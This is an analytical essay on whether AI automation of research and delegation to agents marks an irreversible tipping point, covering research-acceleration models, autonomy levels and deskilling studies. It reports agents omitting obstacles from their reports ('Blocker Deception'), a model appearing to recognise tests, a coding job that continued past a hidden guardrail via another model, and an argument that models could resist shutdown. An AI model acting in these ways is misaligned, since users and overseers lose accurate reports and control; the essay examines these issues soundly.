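Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, so making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that labour has to grow by a factor of about ten, with wide uncertainty.

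The calculation shows that a large personal speed-up and a modest company-wide one can both be true. It is weaker evidence that the polls are accurate, because people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR experiment in which AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%, though they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. METR's attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools gave unreliable results, partly because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI.

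If Cotra is right, the feedback loop also weakens considerably between the gain in labour and the gain in speed. A tenfold increase in labour, which is more than three doublings, has only doubled the pace of progress.

### Davidson's three stages

After reading METR's assessment, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, updated strongly towards earlier full automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He expects earlier automation because AI is already better at AI research than he had realised and is improving faster. An explosion depends on whether progress would keep accelerating after automation even with a fixed supply of computing power. Many other readers of the assessment concluded both that automation would come soon and that an explosion would follow.

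He divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort.
3. More effort produces better AI.

The model with r can include all three. Suppose each doubling of software yields x doublings of labour, each doubling of labour yields y doublings of effort, and each doubling of cumulative effort yields r doublings of software. An explosion requires x × y × r to exceed 1. With x = 1, y = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the product is 0.75 and progress slows. Raising x to 1.5 brings the product to about 1.13, so progress accelerates, though each doubling takes only 6% less time than the last. A moderate change at one stage can therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows, while barely affecting the pace at first.

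Davidson thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate gain on the capability index brought a large gain in labour. The link from labour to effort also looks stronger, since Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without being limited by computing power. He revises his view of the last link only slightly. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort.

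His estimates partly offset one another. Someone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour has to explain the faster progress another way, most likely by a higher return on research effort, which would also strengthen the loop. But the possibility that reinforcement learning caused the faster progress weakens this argument, because a single good idea can raise the pace for a while without raising the return on later research.

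Davidson concludes that an explosion "still could go either way". He estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress then stopped accelerating. He doubts that society could cope with even that pace.

### Whether computing power holds the loop back

The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that ideas need testing. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI can help engineers write scripts and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but those experiments still need electricity, clean data and time on a computer cluster. Faster preparation makes the queue for the computers longer. New chips and data centres also take far longer to build than software takes to write.

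One reply to the concern that computing power will limit this acceleration is that progress recently sped up even though the growth of computing power did not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and Davidson points out that a limit on computing power could still appear later.

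Early evidence might miss such a limit. The table shows how much faster research goes as labour grows, assuming that labour and computing power are equally important and that computing power stays on its old trend. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can make up for a lack of computing power.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
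|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Cotra estimates that ten times the labour has made software progress two to three times as fast. If so, an elasticity of 0.5 looks too low. The other two values remain possible, and their predictions differ little for a tenfold increase in labour. With 100 times the labour, their predictions would differ nearly threefold. At an elasticity of 0.7, research could never become more than about five times as fast, however many AI researchers were added.

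Better software can also let researchers do more with the same computing power. If they find a way to train a model to the same standard with half the computation, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same machines. In the best case, the computation needed for each experiment falls as fast as AI labour grows, and the threshold returns to r = 1. The gain would be smaller if the important experiments had to grow along with the models. Davidson notes that some algorithms may only show their benefits at a larger scale, in which case researchers could not discover them with small tests, however many they ran.

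## How people's relation to technology would change

An intelligence explosion would bring more capable AI sooner, but it would not settle what people do with it. The fourth claim of the tipping point hypothesis is that handing work to AI would make people's relation to technology different in kind. Four questions make that claim easier to test:

1. Who starts the action?
2. Who carries out the steps?
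3. Who checks the result?
4. Who could understand it or refuse it?

A person using a hammer starts the work, carries it out, checks the result and can stop at any time. A washing machine carries out the steps, but a person still starts it, checks the clothes and can stop it. If AI only increases the number of tasks that work this way, people's relation to technology would change in degree. There is a good case for calling it a change in kind if machines also start the work, check the results and control when it stops. The boundary is not sharp, since people check some results and not others.

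### Ihde's four relations

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), the American philosopher Don Ihde described four ways in which technology enters people's experience. In an *embodiment* relation, people perceive or act through a device and hardly notice it, as with glasses. In a *hermeneutic* relation, they read it to learn about the world, as with a thermometer. In an *alterity* relation, they deal with the machine somewhat as they would with another person, as with a cash machine. In a *background* relation, the technology runs unnoticed, as central heating does.

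Ihde's scheme of how people relate to technology already had room for a machine that acts unprompted and unchecked, such as central heating. Glasses only help a person look, whereas a thermometer does the measuring itself. A cash machine does more of the steps, but only when a customer uses it, and the customer can count the notes. Central heating starts by itself when the room cools, and people check it only if they feel cold, although a person chose the temperature and can turn the heating off.

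An AI agent can pass through several of Ihde's four relations in one job, as the user talks to it, leaves it working in the background, and then reads its report. The four relations already cover this, which counts against the idea that people's relation to technology would change in kind. But Ihde classified these relations by how technology appears to its user, not by who is in charge, so heating that switches itself on and an agent that spends the user's money can both count as background technology.

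### From human–computer to human–AI interaction

Some researchers who study how people use computers see AI as a break from earlier technology. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, calls the move from human–computer to human–AI interaction a paradigm shift. In Xu's account, non-AI systems such as office software, washing machines, lifts and automated production lines follow fixed rules, give predictable results and need a person to activate them. AI systems such as ChatGPT and automated vehicles can learn, give uncertain results and sometimes start an action themselves in response to a person's behaviour or surroundings.

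In this account, AI changes who starts a task and who carries out its steps. It also makes results harder to check, because the same request to an AI model can produce a different answer each time, whereas a washing machine that worked yesterday will probably work today.

Xu keeps final authority with people, but this is partly a design recommendation, and a company could build a system that ignores it. Xu also accepts that current AI lacks some of the features on the list. The contrast with older technology is a little too neat as well, because central heating starts by itself and a lift controller chooses which lift to send.

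### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale, based on the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when called on | Plans the work and directs it throughout |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
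| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Can comment, request changes and pause the agent |
| Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or needs permission | Supplies passwords and approves consequential actions |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

A user who asks an AI agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States could take any of five roles. An operator chooses which reports to read and asks the agent for summaries. A collaborator might leave the reading to the agent and do the data analysis themselves. A consultant comments on the agent's plan. An approver sees the plan, but the agent asks for their input only on matters such as a login. An observer receives a finished report.

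Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the model, its tools and the computer are the same in every version. For the tipping point hypothesis, this means that a more capable model may make the observer role practical without forcing anyone to adopt it. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

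The scale covers the second, third and fourth questions well. It leaves out the first because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even an observer started the job. They also allow the user to be another AI agent. If one agent delegates work to a second, and the second delegates to a third, the person who made the original request may never learn that the third exists.

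Approvers have a different problem, which Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping". Someone who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the fifty-first. An agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as filling in routine gaps by itself and asking when an answer could change the outcome. In Codex, the company's coding agent, it may proceed on sensible assumptions if the user doesn't reply, but it waits for a reply on consequential decisions. This puts the user between consultant and approver, and leaves the model to do much of the judging of which decisions are consequential.

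Graded scales of this kind are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea work, and also cites the levels now used for self-driving cars. With so many steps between full human control and none, it is hard to identify one that marks a change in kind rather than degree. Fully autonomous agents may also not be in operation yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they are not, but relies on work from 2025.

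### One trip, booked five ways

Suppose someone needs to get to a sister's wedding in Lisbon. On an early airline reservation terminal, the traveller or a travel agent types one command code to look up flights and another to book one. On a website with menus, the traveller picks a date from a calendar and a flight from a list.

A traveller asks a chatbot to plan four days in Lisbon for under €900, with no early flights. The chatbot compares the options and drafts a plan, and the traveller makes the bookings. An agent that books on request also fills in the forms and pays once the traveller approves a summary. An agent that acts unasked finds a wedding invitation in the traveller's email, detects that fares are rising, books a refundable flight and sends the traveller a message about it.

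| Way of booking | Who starts | Who carries out the steps | Who checks | Who could understand or refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed commands | Traveller | Traveller, one command at a time | Traveller | Traveller |
| Menus | Traveller | Traveller, from a list the site has ranked | Traveller | Traveller can refuse but may not understand the ranking |
| Conversation | Traveller | Chatbot plans, traveller books | Traveller | Traveller can refuse and can ask for reasons |
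| Agent that books on request | Traveller | Agent | Agent, then traveller from a summary | Traveller can refuse before payment |
| Agent that acts unasked | Agent | Agent | Agent, then traveller if they read the message | Traveller can cancel in time |

When a traveller books a flight by talking with an AI system, the system takes over some of the steps. An agent that makes the booking itself takes over nearly all of them. The traveller then has only a summary to check and doesn't see the flights the agent rejected. The traveller still starts the process, unless the agent acts without being asked.

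People start to lose their understanding of a system's choices before those choices become harder to refuse. The loss of understanding begins with menus, well before AI, since a travel website may rank hotels by the commission they pay as well as by price. Travellers can still refuse easily at that stage because nothing is booked until they agree. Refusing becomes harder once an agent books without being asked, because the booking then stands unless the traveller objects, and a traveller who misses the message accepts it by default.

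This reversal of the default is the best candidate for a change in kind rather than degree. It also does not require a better model, since a developer could take an agent that already makes bookings on request and let it make them without being asked.

### Calculators, lifts, autopilots and secretaries

Anyone who expects a change in kind has to explain why older technologies did not cause one. Most people already accept a calculator's answers without checking them, and few could explain how it finds a square root. But they start the calculation themselves, and they can check the root by multiplying it by itself, even if they do not understand how the calculator found it.

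Lifts once had attendants. Passengers now press a button themselves, and inspectors check the machinery for them. A passenger who distrusts the lift can take the stairs, but this is less practical from a high floor.

With satellite navigation, software chooses the steps and the driver carries them out. The software may automatically change the route to avoid a traffic jam. The driver can still ignore any turn and can see whether the road ahead is closed.

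An autopilot makes many small corrections that no pilot requests one by one, but the pilot engages it, watches the instruments and can switch it off. Other flight software has acted without a pilot's command, even without AI. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down on its own, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings activated it on two flights. Nothing caught the bad readings, and the pilots had little chance of understanding or stopping the system in time. The crews could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

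A human secretary is the closest comparison to an AI agent that acts without being asked. A good secretary might book a flight to Lisbon before the employer has thought about it, and the employer might never look at the alternatives. People already hand whole tasks to other people in this way, but doing so with technology would be new. Most people have never had a secretary, so for them delegating like this would also be new in practice.

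The secretary can also refuse an improper instruction, explain a decision and take responsibility for a mistake. AI agents refuse some requests too, but their developers set the limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became easier to trick. The power to refuse therefore belongs partly to a third party, the developer, and one adjustment can affect every customer's agent at once.

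None of the four changes is new on its own, and MCAS combined them all. An agent differs in the range of things it can do. MCAS could only move part of the aircraft's tail, while an agent with access to a computer can do much of what its owner does there. Whether that is a difference of degree or of kind is partly a choice of words, but it makes a general agent harder to test than a lift, which does only a few things, because nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

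### AI that operates a computer

That breadth depends on whether AI can use ordinary software, and progress on this has been quick. When Anthropic introduced "computer use" in October 2024, its model worked inside a virtual computer with a few programs and a limited browser. It viewed the screen through screenshots and moved a virtual mouse. OpenAI released a similar preview, Operator, in January 2025. Feng and colleagues put Operator at the collaborator level.

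By September 2026, the education consultant Furze had concluded in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that AI computer use was solved "for the most part". He based this on trying Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simple jobs, including some that went into making the article. He does not consider either model AGI. In his daily work, Claude operates his browser to manage parts of his website, update course materials and handle business administration. Another copy runs on a screenless computer that holds all his files, and he directs it mostly from his phone.

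Others have had similar results. The software developer Reece (2026) found that Astra could control the image editor Acorn and cut out complex areas of a picture very quickly. When a designer had to leave for a meeting, the host of How I AI, a series about using AI, asked Astra to take over a computer and assemble an episode's thumbnail images in the design program Figma. The host still wanted the designer to have final approval of the images.

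AI has not yet fully solved computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, and takes about 40 minutes a task. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, presented the benchmark as evidence that AI can now use computers for hours at a time.

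An example from Willison shows how little a user may be involved in the steps of a task. While fixing a faulty text box on a web page, Claude Fable wrote code that measured the box in a real browser and sent the figures to a small server, which saved them to a file that Claude could read. When Fable hit a hidden guardrail, the job passed to another model, Opus, which continued with the same tricks and then found, tested and verified the fix. Willison had started the job, but the agent invented the method and did the first check. He came to understand the method afterwards by asking for a written report of every trick used in the session.

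These cases are evidence of a change in who carries out the steps and, less completely, in who checks the result. But a person started the work in all of them, so they provide little evidence about agents that act unasked and only partly support the fourth claim.

### Obstacles missing from the report

A person who delegates a task often sees only the agent's report, so omissions from the report matter. OpenAI tested for them before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under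 the heading "Blocker Deception".

In the Lisbon example, suppose the airline's baggage page fails to load and the agent guesses that a suitcase is included. If the agent then reports only "flight booked", the report is true, but the traveller has no reason to check the baggage allowance, as they would if the agent had mentioned the failure.

Such omissions are also hard to find. Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 10 jobs out of 100 and reports 8 of them. The other 92 reports look clean, and a user who checks them at random will need to check 31 on average to find one of the two that omit an obstacle. If the agent reports 9 of the 10, the user will need to check 46 on average to find the remaining one. As reporting improves, the remaining omissions become harder to find, and users have less reason to look for them.

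OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, so the problem is not a permanent feature of the models. Two tests also can't show how often the omissions happen in ordinary use. Zvi Mowshowitz is less reassured by the similar scores on the other tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and the new Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested.

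*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early users had different complaints, about unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that the models ended too soon. OpenAI believes some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. A task that stops early can be harder to notice than a loop, because it can look finished until someone opens the files.

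### Technology that simply works

*The Window of Critique for AI is Closing Fast* (Furze, 2026) argues that technology escapes criticism once it works, and Furze thinks people will soon stop scrutinizing AI. His main example is the Australian phone network. In 1996, after protests over cables and towers and a High Court challenge by nine councils, a Senate committee devoted a chapter of a report to the network's effect on the environment. The committee wanted phone companies to lose their exemption from local planning laws. That never happened, and Furze says nobody noticed because by then the network worked.

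His second example is from September 2025, when damage to two cables in the Red Sea forced Microsoft to reroute internet traffic for days. Users noticed some slowness, but few questioned their dependence on undersea cables.

AI agents are still conspicuous. Furze compares their usual display, a window full of scrolling text and obscure commands, to a bundle of wires hanging from a telephone pole. Furze expects better design to hide these workings, much as builders hid electric cables behind plasterboard. Agents may also be less common than their enthusiasts suggest. In the summer of 2026, Josh Miller, head of The Browser Company, publicly wondered why "nobody is really using AI agents".

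If he is right, agents will move into what Ihde called the background just as they become reliable enough to act without being asked. People would keep the right to refuse but seldom think of using it. The argument is probably too general, though. Cars work very well, and people still campaign against their fumes, noise and the space they take up. Criticism seems to last where the harm stays visible, so it may not last when the harm comes from an omitted obstacle, which people are unlikely to notice.

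Few callers ever understood how a telephone exchange worked, and they didn't need to, because it connected them to the number they had dialled. An AI agent, however, may choose whom to contact and what to write in the user's name, so users who don't understand how it works won't know why it made those choices.

### Only a tool?

Designers have argued for years about whether AI should be a tool or a teammate. Xu argues that it can be both, provided that people lead. Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reply that treating AI as a teammate risks weakening human oversight. Both sides want people to stay in control but disagree about which description makes that more likely.

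A newer dispute concerns how people may treat AI. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The rule applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, 2026). Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

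He later called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). He argues that if models learn in training that their welfare matters, they will be very hard to control. This argument doesn't depend on his view of consciousness, because a model that behaved as if it had interests to defend could resist being switched off whether or not it felt anything.

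The argument applies more directly to how companies train models than to how customers may treat them. Anthropic could enforce its ban without teaching Claude that its welfare matters, although later models may learn of the ban from news articles in their training data. To defend the ban, Anthropic doesn't need to show that its models suffer. If there is some chance that they do, banning extreme and pointless cruelty is a sensible precaution, since it takes little of value away from users.

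The rule does give the fourth question an unfamiliar answer. A company can now refuse a customer because of how the customer treats its product, whereas lift manufacturers have no policy on how passengers speak to the lift. But the other answers can change even if this dispute is never settled. An agent that books the flight to Lisbon unasked has started the action, even if Suleyman is right that it feels nothing.

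## Whether people could go back

The fifth claim of the tipping point hypothesis is that people could not undo the change in their relation to technology, or could do so only with great difficulty. The change would matter less if they could undo it.

Suppose a hospital wanted its radiologists to read scans without AI again. They might be out of practice. The hospital might also have cut their number by half, stopped training new ones and promised patients same-day results. If it gave up AI, it might lose patients to a rival that kept it. Lost skill, institutions rebuilt around AI and competitive pressure are separate obstacles, and each needs a different remedy.

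### A model of skill and delegation

The most explicit argument for irreversibility concerns skill. It comes from *The enrichment paradox*, the simulation by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han in which a smooth rise in AI ability makes human ability collapse. The model tracks H, people's capability without AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D, the share of tasks they delegate. Two equations give the rate at which each changes:

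dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first term of the capability equation describes learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, a share represented by (1 − D). They learn faster if they already know something (H + ε) and slow down as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε lets a person with no skill begin learning. The second term, βHD, describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

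In the delegation equation, K is the capability of AI. Delegation grows when AI is better than people and shrinks when it is worse, and γ sets how strongly people respond to the difference. The δ term represents peer pressure, which depends on D̄, the average delegation in the population, and can only increase delegation. The factor D(1 − D) makes both effects weak when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

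Together the equations form a feedback loop. People who delegate more practise less, so their skill falls, AI looks better by comparison, and they delegate more.

The loop has two stable end states. In full autonomy, people have all their skill and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In full dependence, they have no skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). A boundary separates the starting points that lead to one from those that lead to the other. With the paper's baseline values, a society can balance on that boundary at a skill level of about 0.78 and 28% delegation when AI capability (K) is 0.50, or at about 0.94 and 9% when K is 0.85. The boundary therefore moves closer to full autonomy as AI improves, so a smaller loss of skill or rise in delegation is enough to send a society toward full dependence.

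Park, Kim and Han then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness in each person's skill and delegation. Average human capability settled at 0.59 when K was 0.85, partway through a collapse that leaves almost none when K reaches 0.95.

### Practice days and AI failures

The simulation also tested a rule that people must do some of their tasks without AI. The results below are for K = 0.90.

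| Tasks people must do without AI | Human capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

*The enrichment paradox* recommends the 20% rule, roughly one day a week without AI, because it preserves 92% more capability than no rule. Capability with no rule is so low, however, that this gain still leaves people with less than a third of full competence. Only the 40% rule raises capability above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience.

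AI outages also help, because they force people to practise. Human capability settles at 0.13 with perfectly reliable AI. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, human capability settles at 0.35, or 2.7 times as high. Few organisations would accept such an unreliable service for that gain, but they could run drills that imitate the outages.

### Where the threshold comes from

In the equations alone, full autonomy stays stable until K reaches 1, when AI matches a fully skilled person. Park, Kim and Han attribute the lower threshold of 0.85 to random variation, which pushes simulated people across the boundary early.

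The outcome also depends on where the society starts. The simulated society begins with a capability of about 0.80 and 10% delegation, so when K is 0.85, AI is already better than the people. With the baseline values, that society becomes dependent even without any randomness in the model. A society that starts with a capability of 0.95 and 2% delegation returns to full autonomy at the same K. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends on how skilled people are when capable AI arrives, and it could differ widely between professions. It also depends on how much of the work AI can do, which neither equation includes.

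The claim that lost skill takes centuries to rebuild is weaker still. The paper's supplement states that a society with no skill and no AI would need about 2,000 steps to return to a capability of 0.5. Solving the capability equation with the same values gives about 92 steps, and another passage in the paper gives a recovery time of 78. Under complete delegation, the fall from 0.80 to 0.05 also takes about 92 steps. In this model, people who lose access to AI regain a good part of their skill about as quickly as they lost it.

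Unskilled people stay dependent on AI because it remains available. As long as it does, they have every reason to keep delegating, so they never get the practice. This is still a trap, but a rule about delegation could get them out of it.

### What the model was fitted to

*The enrichment paradox* takes its speeds of forgetting from four fields: school mathematics, endoscopy, navigation with GPS, and flying. Each field supplies one number, a loss of skill over a period, and the formula converts it into a rate:

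β = −ln(1 − loss) / time

For example, a 21% loss over 12 weeks gives a rate of about 0.02 a week. Any loss over any period would give some rate, so these four fits cannot show that the model is right.

The paper's larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries, using three parameters. Fitting a separate straight line for each country accounts for 98% but uses 30. However, the test uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and the scores end in 2022, before ChatGPT reached classrooms. The fit also uses only the capability equation and takes delegation as given, so it can't test the loop between skill and delegation that the tipping point depends on.

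Another problem is that, by the paper's estimates, the world passed the threshold more than three years ago. The paper estimates K for real systems by dividing an AI model's score by an expert's on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. This gives 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its K to 0.83, but GPT-4o reached 0.94 a year later.

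Human competence has not visibly collapsed since. Perhaps test scores overstate what people can delegate, as the gap between self-contained tasks and longer workflows suggests. Or a slow collapse may have already begun. The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts in a real profession, which makes its prediction hard to refute. The paper calls the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact", which seems right.

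### Students who asked for the answer

The school figure comes from a good experiment that measured something slightly different. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then sat an exam without help. During practice, some classes had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, others had a tutoring version that had been given the solutions and offered hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes.

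Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam. The harm therefore came from how the plain chatbot helped. Students most often asked it for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. Students who used it did not think they had learned less.

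The 17% is a gap between two groups, averaged over four exams, each taken right after practice. *The enrichment paradox* treats it as a decline that built up over four sessions. But these students had learned less mathematics that day, rather than forgotten what they once knew, and nobody tested whether they caught up later.

Newer experiments found a similar effect when people let AI do the exercise. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems. They gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar, then removed it without warning before the final problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, participants who had been given AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers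 solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this last gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The session took about 15 minutes, far too short to show the effects of years of use.

Other results show that AI does not always erode learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. When tested without help, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 5.1 points higher a week later. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading. Contractor and Reyes also compared 13 randomised experiments and found a modest positive effect on average, with losses mostly where AI could do the practice for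 the learner.

AI help may also slow people's learning without reducing the skill they already have. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could buy help from AI. All three groups improved. The average reward rate rose by 1.95 for people without AI, by 1.66 where help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap, though the statistical evidence for the difference is weak.

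### Endoscopists and pilots

Researchers need to study experienced workers to find out whether people lose a skill they already have. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known case, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI.

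That is a relative fall of about 21% on a measure that matters to patients. But the study only compared two periods, so differences in the patients or the time of year could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether people can go back. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures at first and in 27.2% after losing the AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no gain or loss in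 the less experienced group.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial also has weaknesses, including a cruder measure of detection and very few final-phase procedures for some of the less experienced doctors. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up after AI was introduced.

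Training with AI could even improve doctors' later work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, though the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists.

The model uses a figure of 38% for the share of pilots who failed basic tasks after long use of autopilots. *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), the source cited for this figure, studied how automation affects what pilots think about. It was not designed to measure the loss of skill over a career. The model also treats the share of pilots who failed as the share of ability each pilot had lost. A 38% failure rate on a parking test would not mean that the average driver had lost 38% of their ability to park.

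A companion study by Casner, Geven and colleagues, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested flying skill directly by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varying how much of the automation they could use. According to Inside Science, testers sat behind the pilots, introduced failures and asked them every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

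The sample was small, and the study had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Hand-flying skills also don't always survive so well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that their precision varied with their level of practice and training.

Judging by these studies, people are likely to lose some skill when they stop thinking through a task themselves. None found a threshold beyond which skill collapses, and the one trial that took the AI away found no lasting loss.

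### When nobody trains the next generation

A profession can lose a skill even if no member forgets it. Suppose 5% of the people who can do a job without AI leave each year, and newcomers learn to do it only with AI. After ten years, 60% of the original group remain, and after twenty years, 36%. Tests of the remaining experienced workers would show no decline in their skill over that time.

Current data would probably miss such a decline. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use are much better evidence of how people apply existing skills than of whether they learn new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. The paper concludes that nobody can tell whether learning is eroding on a large scale.

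The way new programmers learn seems to have changed. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) interviewed junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules and the overall design of the software. Most thought they now learned faster but less deeply.

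Those small questions also showed senior staff what a junior didn't understand. A firm that wanted to go back would have to rebuild this informal teaching as well as the skill itself, after some of the people who could teach had left.

Firms also reorganise in ways that have little to do with training. The software company that ordered double the output moved much of its code review to AI once people could no longer keep up. If it gave up AI now, its people would have to write and review all the code themselves. Its reviewers may be as capable as ever, but there are too few of them for the amount of code the company now expects.

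How quickly an institution could recover depends on what training and documentation it has kept. *The enrichment paradox* links a high value of its parameter ε to training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. In its model, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 shortens recovery from 78 steps to 28. The exact figures mean little outside the model, but the advice to maintain training is sensible, because it is cheaper to keep a small scheme running than to start one after the last teacher has retired.

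### Competitors who keep using AI

Even a firm with skilled staff and a good training scheme may not be able to afford to go back alone. How much it would lose depends on what its customers pay for. Based on Demirer and colleagues' estimates for software developers, a team that gave up AI would lose about 64% of its coding activity but only about 23% of its releases. Losing 23% is serious in a competitive market, but a firm could survive it more easily than losing 64%.

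Competition can also prevent firms from preserving skills they all want to keep. Suppose ten firms hire from the same pool of workers. A weekly practice day costs a firm £1 million a year and maintains skills worth £3 million a year to the industry. The ten firms share that benefit equally because workers change employers. A firm that introduces the practice day alone pays £1 million and gets back £300,000. If all ten do it, each pays £1 million and gets back £3 million. No firm has a reason to go first, even though all would be better off under a common rule.

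Aviation has moved in that direction. *The enrichment paradox* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended more manual flying during quiet phases of flight. A regulator can ask this of every airline at once, so no airline falls behind by complying. Such coordination is harder where competitors are in different countries, or where an occupation has no regulator, as in most programming.

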